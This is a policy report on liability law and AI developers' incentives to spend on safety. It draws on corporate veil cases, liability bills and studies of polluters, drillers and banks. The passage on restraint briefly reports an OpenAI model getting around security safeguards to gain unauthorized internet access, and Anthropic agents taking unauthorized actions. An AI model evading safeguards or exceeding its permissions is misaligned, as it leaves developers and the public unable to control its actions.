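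Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives victims no extra claim. Under Delaware law, Anthropic's directors must balance outsiders' interests against shareholders', but they owe those outsiders no duty, and only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balancing requirement.

### Money that left before the disaster

A company might pay out its money before it goes bankrupt, but bankruptcy law lets a trustee recover some of these transfers. The trustee can take back money that the company moved to keep it from creditors. The same applies to money it transferred for too little in return, if the company was insolvent or the payment left it with too little capital for its business. The federal rule covers the two years before bankruptcy, and most state laws allow about four.

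The oil company Kerr-McGee lost a case under these rules. It moved its valuable oil and gas fields into a new company in the mid-2000s and left decades of pollution claims with its old chemicals business, Tronox, which went bankrupt in 2009. A judge found that the transfer had defrauded creditors, and Kerr-McGee's new owner settled for $5.15 billion in 2014. A developer that moved its cash and best models to a sister company, leaving the dangerous products behind, would risk the same result.

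But these rules wouldn't recover most of what an AI developer spends. If Anthropic pays $100 billion for computing power at a fair price, it gets something of equal value, so there is nothing to take back. The rules also don't reach shareholders' gains from selling to other investors. When an employee sells $10 million of shares to an investment fund, the money comes from the fund, so the developer is no poorer. If a disaster makes the shares worthless a month later, the fund bears the loss and the employee keeps the $10 million.

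Victims also have trouble stopping a company from spending its money while they sue. In *Grupo Mexicano v. Alliance Bond Fund* (1999), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally can't freeze a defendant's assets just because someone is suing it for money. Some state laws let plaintiffs secure particular assets before judgment, usually under strict conditions. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a tort case can take several years or decades to reach a final judgment. A developer that holds $200 billion when the worm spreads and loses $30 billion a year would have $50 billion left after five years of litigation.

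### Assets held abroad

An American bankruptcy legally covers the company's property anywhere in the world, but a trustee who wants to sell a data center in another country usually needs help from the courts there. Dozens of countries have adopted a common procedure for requesting and giving that help, but local creditors may seize the property first.

The Chevron case shows how hard it can be to collect across borders. Ecuador's courts eventually set the company's liability for oil pollution in the Amazon at $9.5 billion, but Chevron had almost nothing left in Ecuador to seize. An American judge ruled in 2014 that the plaintiffs' lawyers had won the award by fraud and barred them from profiting from it in the United States. In 2018 an Ontario court refused to let the plaintiffs take the assets of Chevron's Canadian subsidiary, because the subsidiary was a separate company that owed them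 nothing.

American victims would face similar problems if the worm came from a foreign developer's model. They might win in an American court, but they would then need a court in the developer's country to enforce the judgment. Chinese courts have rarely enforced American judgments.

### Three kinds of owner

The worm's victims would be best off if the lab were a division of a large company. Meta's AI researchers, for example, work for a company with $217 billion of net assets and a very profitable advertising business. If such a lab causes $300 billion of harm, the whole company owes the damages, and victims can pursue its assets without having to pierce the corporate veil.

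Suppose instead that a company as rich as Alphabet put its lab into a subsidiary with $20 billion and kept the two properly separate. The victims would collect about 7 cents on the dollar unless they could pierce the veil or prove that the parent itself had been careless. Piercing would be difficult. In *Fletcher v. Atex* (1995), people who said a subsidiary's keyboards had injured them sued its parent, Kodak. The court applied Delaware law and refused to pierce the veil, although Kodak managed the subsidiary's cash, had to approve its major spending and put its logo on some of the subsidiary's documents.

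The victims would have a better chance of proving that the parent itself was careless. A frontier model needs the parent's data centers, and the parent's executives probably decide when to put it into search engines and phones. If people with no position at the subsidiary made the decisions that let the worm happen, victims could reach all of the parent's assets under the reasoning in *Bestfoods*. Because Google has a lab in London, victims could also sue in England, where courts can hold a parent liable if it takes over the management of a dangerous activity.

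A stand-alone lab has no rich parent company, so its victims can usually recover only what the lab itself can pay. OpenAI's controlling nonprofit oversees safety at the company, so victims could argue that it was negligent too, but much of its wealth is OpenAI stock, which would become worthless if the company failed.

A minority investor owes victims nothing as a shareholder. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares with almost no votes, so a court has little reason to treat either company as Anthropic's alter ego. They could still be liable for their own conduct, such as selling access to Claude through their cloud services. If courts treat an AI model as a product, victims could sue Amazon or Google as sellers. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a laptop battery that exploded, even though another company had sold it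 through Amazon's website. But many states protect sellers who did not cause the defect, and a court might decide that cloud access is a service instead of a product.

Victims could recover far more from Amazon as a seller, or from a partner that supplies technology, than from a shareholder. In the Character.AI case, the judge also let the mother pursue claims against Google over its alleged role in building the chatbot. Google had licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders. Kahn reports that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, so a richer second defendant can matter a great deal.

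Bankruptcy does not automatically end claims against people outside the company. The Sackler family, which owned Purdue Pharma, took about $11 billion out of the company during the opioid crisis and put much of it in overseas trusts and family companies. The family offered to return billions if the bankruptcy court blocked all further lawsuits against them. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the court could not block the lawsuits without the victims' consent. The family later agreed to pay at least $6.5 billion, more than it had offered. An AI developer's parent or officers would therefore have to persuade victims to settle.

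### OpenAI's support for a liability shield

Legislators can change these rules. Illinois bill SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability for their worst accidents. PPC Land reports that State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it on February 4, 2026. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground as the state tries to* that OpenAI backed the bill.

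Under the bill, a developer would not be liable if its model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion of property damage. This would include attacks in which the model helped someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The exemption would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety plan. Munis found nothing in the bill to enforce the plan.

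If the worm's developer had been careless but not reckless, the shield would have cut its liability from $300 billion to nothing. It would still have been liable for a smaller accident that killed 99 people. In the earlier model of safety spending, a developer that faces no liability spends nothing on care, unless its owners fear losing customers and share value. The shield would have gone much further than limited liability by protecting the company's assets as well as its shareholders'.

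OpenAI argued that the bill reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. It also wanted state laws to lead to a single national framework. The law professor Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible", since developers would get almost complete protection in return for very little. Lior told Munis that intent or recklessness is an unusually easy standard for a company doing something so dangerous. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another, SB 3261, which would have required safety plans and incident reports and made developers liable when their models seriously harmed children.

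A better case for a shield rests on Ramakrishnan's argument that fear of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, because their own research could become evidence against them. Everyone else depends on that research to learn how dangerous the models are. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a possible reward for outside audits and openness. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would offer a conditional shield to developers that disclose how they trained their models and what they designed them to do, VentureBeat (2025) reported. SB 3444 required too little of developers to justify a shield, since they could have published a plan and then ignored it.

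SB 3444 was still in committee in April and has not become law. In July, Illinois enacted a different AI bill, SB 315, which will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028.

### A proposal for strict liability

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous uses of advanced AI, published a model bill in July 2026 that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) covers harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, does more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. OpenAI's preferred bill, by contrast, would have removed liability at almost the same threshold.

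The worm's victims would no longer have to prove that the developer was careless or that its model was defective. The developer could not argue that the model had acted on its own. Nor could it use contracts to force victims into arbitration or to make the startup cover the damages. If several frontier developers had trained or modified the model, victims could collect their full damages from any one of them, which might let them reach a richer defendant. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release.

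Victims would still have to prove that this model caused their injuries. The bill would not increase what the developer could pay, because it doesn't require insurance or minimum assets. It also exempts passive investors and lenders, as well as directors who don't manage AI development day to day. The developer in the example would lose its best defenses, but victims would still get 67 cents on the dollar.

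The bill could change the liability of those who control a developer, because it covers anyone who does so "through day-to-day managerial authority" over building or releasing models. A parent company that managed its subsidiary's model releases would be strictly liable too. The wording might also cover a chief executive who both controls a developer and manages its models, though a court could read it more narrowly. Like *Bestfoods*, the bill gives a parent company a reason to stay out of its subsidiary's safety decisions.

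The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when all the relevant decisions happened inside a few secretive labs. It compares frontier AI to blasting and toxic chemicals, which remain dangerous even with safeguards. The institute has also published a product liability bill that would treat the developer as the manufacturer of its model. Distributors and deployers could also be liable under the bill (Future of Life Institute, 2026).

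Kahn reports that strict liability gained support in autumn 2026, but warns that it might not work, could restrict open models, and might push developers to compete with their own customers. A developer that must pay for the harm customers cause with its model may prefer to keep the model and offer the finished service itself. Ramakrishnan defends negligence liability because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others. The public can lose those benefits under full liability, as in the earlier example of a worthwhile project that the owners would turn down.

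Strict liability seems most useful for accidents in which nobody outside the lab can reconstruct the decisions.

### Bills in Congress

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) from the AI policy news site Transformer. The clause fits an agent that breaks into a hospital's computers while doing an innocent task. It fits the worm less well, because the model produced what the criminal asked for. The argument for the clause is that a developer chooses how to train an agent, while a stranger has no way to avoid the agent. The argument against it is that liability could deprive people of useful agents, which will sometimes do harm even when their developer has been careful.

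Other proposals would also make it easier to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government bring cases, according to a summary on the Senate Judiciary Committee website. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, that would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat released another draft in October.

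None of these is law. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of some AI legislation. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House to resist them.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union has gone further than the United States. Its new product liability directive, which applies to products released after December 9, 2026, explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

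The directive would help patients hurt by the worm, because a manufacturer owes them no less when a criminal also contributed to the harm. It would not help the hospitals, because only individuals can claim and damage to property used solely for business isn't covered. If the developer is outside the EU, victims can also claim from the company that imported its product or represents it there. The old rules let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defective products at €70 million or more. The new directive removes that option, which could matter greatly after an AI disaster.

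Supporters argued that the previous directive, from 1985, was written for physical goods and left victims of faulty software with uncertain rights. Industry groups objected that easier claims and forced disclosure would lead to more lawsuits. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have helped victims prove negligence, but withdrew it in 2025. AI Standard of Care, a website on AI liability, reports that the Commission saw "no foreseeable agreement" among member states.

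### Anthropic's position

Anthropic wants to keep ordinary tort liability, but its main proposals aim to prevent disasters. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out five principles for legislation, which do not include liability. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside the labs, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of frontier development.

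Anthropic's clearest recent statement on liability came a month earlier, after someone leaked a federal bill it had drafted. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, wrote that the draft "preserves the role of state common law on liability" and that its threshold for catastrophic risk "does not absolve companies of liability". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the statement and criticizes the draft as too weak in other ways, including its limits on state regulation.

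Amodei's proposals could still make developers easier to sue. If Congress required a risk assessment before each release and a developer skipped it, victims could use that as strong evidence of negligence. Outside evaluators would also create records of what the developer knew, so a family suing over the hospital worm could rely on more than the developer's own account of its decisions. The developer would still have only $200 billion to pay victims.

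## What happened to risk in other industries when owners' liability changed?

Companies usually took more risk when their owners had less to lose, and less risk when their owners had more to lose. The evidence comes from chemical plants, oil wells and banks, where a court or legislature changed the rules for some firms but not for similar ones. Several studies of banks found no effect or the opposite one. None of the studies in any of these industries covers anything like an AI catastrophe.

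### Chemical plants whose parents gained protection

The 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling limited when a parent company must pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution, but it changed the law in only part of the United States. Before the ruling, federal appeals courts in seven of eleven regions had made parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary or, in some regions, if they could have controlled it. Courts in the other four had already required the government to pierce the corporate veil, so the ruling made little difference there.

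Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the two groups of regions using federal records of toxic releases from 1994 to 2003. The records covered the plants of almost 7,000 parent companies. Their main comparison was between each plant and plants elsewhere that had the same parent or used the same chemicals.

In the five years after the ruling, ground pollution rose by 5 to 9 percent at the subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection, relative to the comparison plants. At subsidiaries of publicly traded companies, it rose by about 17 percent. The affected plants made about 15 percent fewer waste-reducing changes to equipment and processes, but they did not produce more or hire more people.

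Akey and Appel found no increase at plants in the same regions that had no parent company. If a regional change in the economy or in attitudes to pollution had caused the pattern, it should have affected those plants too. Akey and Appel also found no clear change in air or water pollution, which the cleanup law mostly does not cover.

The increase came mainly from subsidiaries that were slow to pay their suppliers, and it was about three times as large where the parent was close to financial distress. This fits the theory, because a parent's protection matters only if the subsidiary can't pay for its own cleanup. The increase was also concentrated in companies whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price, as the comparison between shares and options predicts.

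Investors apparently expected the ruling and welcomed it. Around the time of the oral arguments, shares in companies with many affected plants gained about 1 percent relative to others. They did not move when the Court announced its decision.

The direction of the effect on pollution is more certain than its size. About 85 percent of the records show no ground pollution, and zero has no logarithm, so Akey and Appel add one pound to every figure before taking logs. On that scale, a plant that goes from nothing to 2,000 pounds counts as much as one that goes from 1,000 pounds to 2 million. They report that adding 1,000 pounds instead makes no material difference. The evidence is also limited because companies report their own emissions and because eleven regions are few for this kind of comparison, although the result holds when any one region is left out.

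In 1997, before the ruling, plants in the affected regions reported process improvements to reduce waste for 7.7 percent of their chemicals, compared with 6.1 percent elsewhere. That may show that the threat of liability had been working, but some of the later fall in improvements could also be a drift back towards the average.

### Texas oil wells after the state required bonds

The owner of an exhausted oil well is supposed to plug it, because an open well can leak oil and salty water. A small driller could instead sell the oil, go bankrupt and leave the well for the state to plug. In 2001 Texas passed a law that made every driller buy a bond, which is a promise from an insurer or bank to pay if the driller doesn't. The law left limited liability in place but increased what the state could collect. It also gave insurers a reason to examine each driller's finances and safety record.

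Drillers had to comply with the bond requirement when they next renewed their annual license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state had assigned the renewal months, so firms could not choose when the rule applied to them. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, could therefore compare the output of small firms that already had bonds with that of similar firms that did not need them yet.

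Many small firms left the industry rather than buy a bond. The table gives exit rates for years running from March to February, taken from the online appendix to Boomhower's article.

| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

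Firms outside the largest fifth also produced about 5 percent less oil and gas once they had bonds. License renewals in other years had no measurable effect on output. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records.

The environment benefited too. Before the rule, small firms that went out of business abandoned about 9 wells for every 100 leases they had operated, compared with about 3 afterwards. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23 percent. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, shows that small drillers accounted for the improvement in water protection, while large drillers' violations hardly changed.

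Some of this improvement came from the worst drillers leaving, and the figures do not measure how much more care the remaining drillers took. The results for abandoned wells and violations also compare Texas before and after the rule, so another change in the state at that time could explain part of them. This is less of a concern for the output result because firms became subject to the rule in different months.

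The problem continued despite bonds. In May 2025, Texas had more than 150,000 inactive wells, and nearly 8,900 of them had no solvent owner (Oil & Gas Watch, *Texas lawmakers approve bill setting deadline to plug old oil and gas*, 2025). That month the legislature passed a bill requiring operators to plug wells inactive for at least 15 years (Texas Tribune, 2025).

The problem may persist partly because companies can sell old wells before they have to pay to plug them. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue wells are transferred often and tend to go to firms with little revenue themselves. Transferred wells keep producing about as much as similar wells, but their new owners are less likely to plug them.

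### Dangerous work that moves to small firms

A worker who breathes in a chemical today may develop cancer in twenty years, which gives an employer time to restructure to avoid liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that large companies respond to such delayed harms by handing dangerous tasks to small, separate firms. By the time the workers fall ill, the small firm may have no money to compensate them or may no longer exist.

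American liability rules for such harms changed in the early 1970s. Ringleb and Wiggins compared how many small corporations entered hazardous industries with how many entered less hazardous ones. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20 percent between 1967 and 1980.

That effect is very large to attribute to one motive, and the study had no direct evidence of why anyone founded a company. Small firms might also enter because stricter liability raises established producers' costs and pushes up prices, which makes it easier for newcomers to compete even if they can pay for any harm they cause.

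Anna Alberini and David Austin found less evidence of a surge in new firms. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (2002), they compared states that made polluters strictly liable with states that did not. They found that strict liability made toxic releases rarer and less severe, but only when they allowed for the possibility that pollution had influenced which states adopted the rule. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes, but the number of small firms did not necessarily grow.

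Large companies can also move dangerous work into their own subsidiaries. The Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries* describes research in which each extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39 percent more toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and companies with dirtier businesses may have more layers for other reasons. The *Bestfoods* study is better evidence that protecting the parent from liability changes what the subsidiary does.

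### Banks whose shareholders could pay twice

Before the 1930s, most American bank shareholders had double liability. If their bank failed and could not repay its depositors, they lost their shares and could also owe up to the shares' par value, a fixed amount that the bank set when it issued them. For example, an investor who had paid $1,500 for ten shares with a par value of $100 each would lose the $1,500 and could owe another $1,000. The official who wound up the bank collected this money for the depositors and other creditors.

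Congress imposed double liability on all national banks in the 1860s, and each state set the rule for the banks it chartered. Thirty-four states had chosen double liability by 1930. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability*, ten states kept ordinary limited liability, which bank historians call single liability, while Colorado had triple liability and California unlimited liability.

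Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, compared states with single and double liability and found that banks with double liability generally took less risk. They held more capital and more assets they could quickly turn into cash. Between 1892 and 1930, states with single liability had more bank failures in ordinary years but fewer during banking crises, especially in 1930. Grossman concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread.

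This study's weakness is that it compares whole states. A farming state with many tiny banks may have had more failures than an industrial state under any liability rule, particularly when crop prices collapsed.

*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) uses records of about 4,200 state-chartered banks during the Great Depression and matches banks of similar size in neighboring states within the same Federal Reserve district. Banks with single liability got into serious trouble 29 percent more often. They were 20 percent more likely to close permanently and 69 percent more likely to sell to another bank, then a common way to rescue a failing bank.

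Aldunate and colleagues used national banks to check whether states with single liability had simply suffered a worse depression. National banks' shareholders had double liability in every state, so a worse depression should have hurt those banks too. The result held after the researchers allowed for this. They also found no sign that states with single liability regulated their banks more loosely in general.

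Their study is stronger evidence about the Depression than Grossman's because it follows individual banks. But it does not prove that single liability made bankers more reckless. Depositors at single-liability banks had less protection, so they may have rushed to withdraw their money and brought down banks that would otherwise have survived.

Double liability ended soon after 1933. During the Depression, many shareholders were billed when they were already struggling, although they had played no part in running the bank. Depositors had lost money anyway, and the new federal deposit insurance seemed to protect them better. The legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller later called the repeal a mistake. But a rule that makes passive investors liable for payments during a disaster is likely to lose support when it is applied.

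### Bankers who married after the law changed

Nineteenth-century bankers could be personally liable when their banks failed. Under the older marriage laws, much of a wife's property passed to her husband, so his creditors could take it. New England states passed laws at different times that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married afterward.

Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England banks from 1867 to 1880. They compared banks whose managers had married before and after marital property laws limited the liability of newly married bankers. Banks run by the better-protected managers borrowed more, made more risky and fraudulent loans, and took longer to admit their losses. They then lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

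Bankers who married later were presumably younger, and young bankers may take more risks regardless of the law. But the effects were largest for those whose liability had fallen the most, which age would not obviously explain. The study is unusually relevant to who needs to face a loss because it concerns the people who decided which loans to make, and most shareholders never make such decisions.

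### Studies that found no effect, or the opposite

The clearest negative result comes from *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018), a study of banks in New York and New Jersey. State-chartered banks had double liability in New York and single liability in New Jersey, while national banks had double liability in both. The study compares the gap between state and national banks in New York with the same gap in New Jersey, which removes the effects of the local economy and of having different supervisors.

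Anderson and colleagues found no significant difference in cash or capital holdings between banks with and without double liability from December 1925 to June 1929. If anything, banks with double liability held slightly less of both.

Their explanation is that double liability changed depositors' behavior as well as shareholders'. Shareholders with more to lose want a safer bank. But depositors who can collect from shareholders have less reason to watch the bank or to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble, so the bank can take risks that would otherwise have led them to withdraw. The two effects may cancel out.

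The deposit figures support this account. During the Depression, banks with single liability lost an extra 2.75 percentage points of their deposits every six months. They had also been paying higher interest, apparently because depositors wanted compensation for the added risk.

This result conflicts less with the study of 4,200 banks than it seems to. Aldunate and colleagues also found that banks with single liability had no less cash and no more debt than other banks in 1928, yet more of them failed. Single liability may have led to worse loans, which neither study could observe because loan quality is harder to see in a bank's accounts than cash or capital. Or the banks may have behaved alike until the Depression, when those with single liability gambled to recover their first losses. Both explanations are consistent with risk shifting, but so far they are guesses.

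Other studies also reach conflicting results. Aldunate and colleagues report that Kris Mitchener found no clear link between shareholders' liability and bank closures in county records from 1929 to 1933. Charles Calomiris and Berry Wilson studied about 40 New York City banks in the same years and found that limited liability was associated with less volatile assets. Tyler Goodspeed studied the years before 1863 and found that single liability was associated with more bank failures during the Panic of 1837 but not in calmer years, the reverse of Grossman's pattern.

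The evidence on risk shifting by indebted companies is also mixed. Akey and Appel cite several studies that found it and several that did not. In one that did not, Erik Gilje found that oil and gas companies took less risk when exploring as they approached financial distress.

Most of these contrary findings involve creditors who can protect themselves. Depositors can withdraw their money and banks can refuse to renew loans, so a reckless borrower soon loses funding. People living near a chemical plant can do much less, and the *Bestfoods* study found that pollution rose when parent companies gained protection from liability. Future victims of an AI disaster are more like the plant's neighbors than like depositors, so the strongest reason to think extra liability would not reduce risk applies only weakly to them.

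### What carries over to AI developers

In Texas the bond requirement changed the behavior of small drillers but hardly affected large ones, because the large ones could already pay to plug their wells. The study's "large" drillers start at about $1 million of revenue a year. Whether a similar requirement would affect companies as rich as Alphabet or Anthropic therefore depends less on their size in dollars than on their size relative to the harm they could cause.

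By that standard, whether an AI developer resembles a large driller or a small one depends on the size of the accident. Anthropic has about $200 billion, so for a $20 billion accident it resembles the large drillers, and making its owners liable for more would probably change little. But it could pay less than 2 percent of the cost of a million deaths, which means it has much less relative to that harm than many of the drillers that left the industry.

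The *Bestfoods* study also shows that big companies can respond to a change in liability. The effect was nearly three times as strong for publicly traded parents as for the full sample. This finding applies most directly to a developer that puts its AI lab into a thinly funded subsidiary, and less to Anthropic's public shareholders, who have no subsidiary to instruct and little say over safety.

Large AI developers also have a high market value to protect, while a driller with a few nearly exhausted wells has hardly any future profits to lose. Adding or removing legal liability might therefore change a developer's behavior by a smaller percentage than it changed the drillers'.

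The size of the response is the hardest finding to apply to AI developers. In the earlier worked example, doubling the amount a developer's owners could lose would reduce the remaining risk by 29 to 50 percent, depending on the curve. Double liability roughly doubled what bank shareholders could lose if their shares traded near par value. Banks with single liability got into trouble 29 percent more often, so double liability was associated with about 22 percent less trouble, slightly below the model's range. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because no amount of care could have saved some banks from the Depression.

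The rarity of catastrophes is a more serious obstacle. Every oil well eventually needs plugging and a chemical plant produces waste every day, so the managers in those studies were deciding whether to pay a roughly predictable bill. A developer's managers have to judge a danger that has never occurred, and if they believe it is negligible, a larger penalty will have little effect on them. Liability should therefore do more to reduce harms that developers already see, such as fraud or hacking with their models, than to prevent a catastrophe that they consider far-fetched.

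The insurers that helped to clean up the Texas oil fields could look at a driller's past violations and charge more for a bad record. Insurers would also have less evidence for setting AI developers' premiums, because no developer has a record of catastrophes, and a record of small accidents may be a poor guide to the chance of a very large one.

Banking crises are the closest match in these studies because they were rare and hit many firms at once. But they had precedents. Bankers in 1929 could remember the panic of 1907, and they still made loans that failed in enormous numbers under both liability rules. The banking evidence suggests that owners' liability can reduce risk in a rare disaster, but it gives no reason to expect that liability would prevent one.

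The findings about avoidance apply to AI better than the percentages do. They require only that a company have time and a legal way to separate itself from a danger, and AI developers may have both. Developers could not easily hand over the training of frontier models to small firms, which can't afford it, but they could hand over riskier uses of a finished model, much as oil companies sell their old wells. A startup with $5 million could run AI agents in hospitals or power stations, pay the developer for access, and go bankrupt after the first serious accident. If the law made developers liable for their own conduct but not for the conduct of customers like this, more of the dangerous work would probably end up with firms that can't pay for the harm.

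## Is limited liability the main cause of too little spending on AI safety?

Limited liability is probably one of several causes, and its importance depends on the size of the disaster. A company worth more than a trillion dollars has a strong reason to prevent a $20 billion accident. But if a disaster could cost tens of trillions, its owners can lose only a small fraction of that, so the cap on their losses may matter more than any other cause.

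### Do developers spend too little?

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research and development used about 12 percent.

Six percent is weak evidence of underspending, because it covers one week and leaves out salaries, and some safety work needs little computing power. Nobody knows what the right share is. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its computing power between improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. In the model, moving some computing power from customers to safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller.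 If the catastrophe did as much harm as a million deaths, even the smaller reduction would be worth about $1.5 trillion. These results depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody has measured.

In a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, 70 percent of machine learning researchers wanted society to give AI safety research more priority, or much more. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout notes that fewer people chose "much more" when the question's examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that developers especially neglect catastrophic risks. But it is easy for respondents to want more safety research when they don't have to say what should be cut to pay for it.

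Developers probably do spend too little on safety, and some of the best evidence comes from one developer's own decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that capabilities progress had to slow so that prevention could keep up. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two months later the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects, after moving dozens in the preceding months. Anthropic's managers evidently thought the earlier allocation had become too small. None of this evidence shows how much developers underspend.

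### Restraint that no court ordered

Developers have also given up time and money for safety when no court made them. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August 2026. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again in September, after one of them got around its security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI said that pause lasted from September 20 to October 1.

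Anthropic also paused some training, as well as some tests of its models' hacking abilities, after its agents took unauthorized actions (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). In November it delayed the main training run for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The company also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better safeguards against misuse.

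Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down lets competitors gain on them. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead. But the losses were limited because Anthropic kept selling its existing models and doing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects will make up for some of the delay.

These decisions show that developers respond to more than the damages a court might award. An agent that escapes its test environment alarms customers, staff and legislators long before anyone sues. But developers may still be taking too little care. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Anthropic's steps but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and probably an agreement with China. If so, no single developer could take enough care on its own, however much its owners stood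 to lose.

### Trout's argument

Trout used to think developers take too little care mainly because of their inability to pay. In December 2025 he changed his mind and concluded that several other causes matter at least as much: the race for market share, the ease of copying safety research, start-ups' fear of running out of money, and founders' overconfidence. He also considers whether developers expect the government to rescue them, but is less sure about that.

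Trout's main illustration is a thought experiment in which the law requires OpenAI and xAI to hold $20 billion in cash at all times in case of a major accident. He expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act very differently, even if the requirement were $80 billion, and concludes that much more than judgment-proofness explains their behavior.

That answer is plausible, but it proves less than it seems. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster, developers with $20 billion and $80 billion both spend nothing on prevention, so requiring developers to hold more cash would change nothing even if the inability to pay were the only problem. That result depends on the example's assumed starting risk of 1 percent. At 10 percent, raising a developer's assets from $20 billion to $80 billion would triple its safety spending, from $0.7 billion to $2.1 billion. If Altman and Musk still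 did nothing differently in that case, that would support Trout's view.

Trout chose $20 billion because he thinks no company can buy much more liability insurance than that. It is not an estimate of how much harm an AI model could do. A developer that can easily pay $20 billion may still be unable to pay a fiftieth of the damage from a larger disaster. His argument is therefore much stronger for medium-sized accidents than for the catastrophes that worry him most.

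Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI risks, although he says it did not fund the research. His job gives him a reason to favor this ranking of causes. If the main problem were that developers can't pay for enormous disasters, $20 billion of insurance would do little to solve it. Insurance looks more useful if the main problems are ones an insurer could address by inspecting developers and funding safety research. His ranking may still be right, but it is a judgment, because he does not measure the causes he compares.

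### The race for market share

A developer competing with rivals spends its money on whatever will most improve its position against them, which includes some safety work. Customers dislike chatbots that invent facts, so a developer that solved this problem would win business. But a customer gains almost nothing from a slightly lower chance that the developer's model will help start a pandemic, and won't pay more for it. Trout concludes that competition encourages developers to fix frequent, visible failures and neglect rare catastrophes.

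The pressure to underspend on safety is strongest when investors expect a few companies to take most of the market. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, says $7 trillion is at stake and reports that industry insiders think the race may be incompatible with safety.

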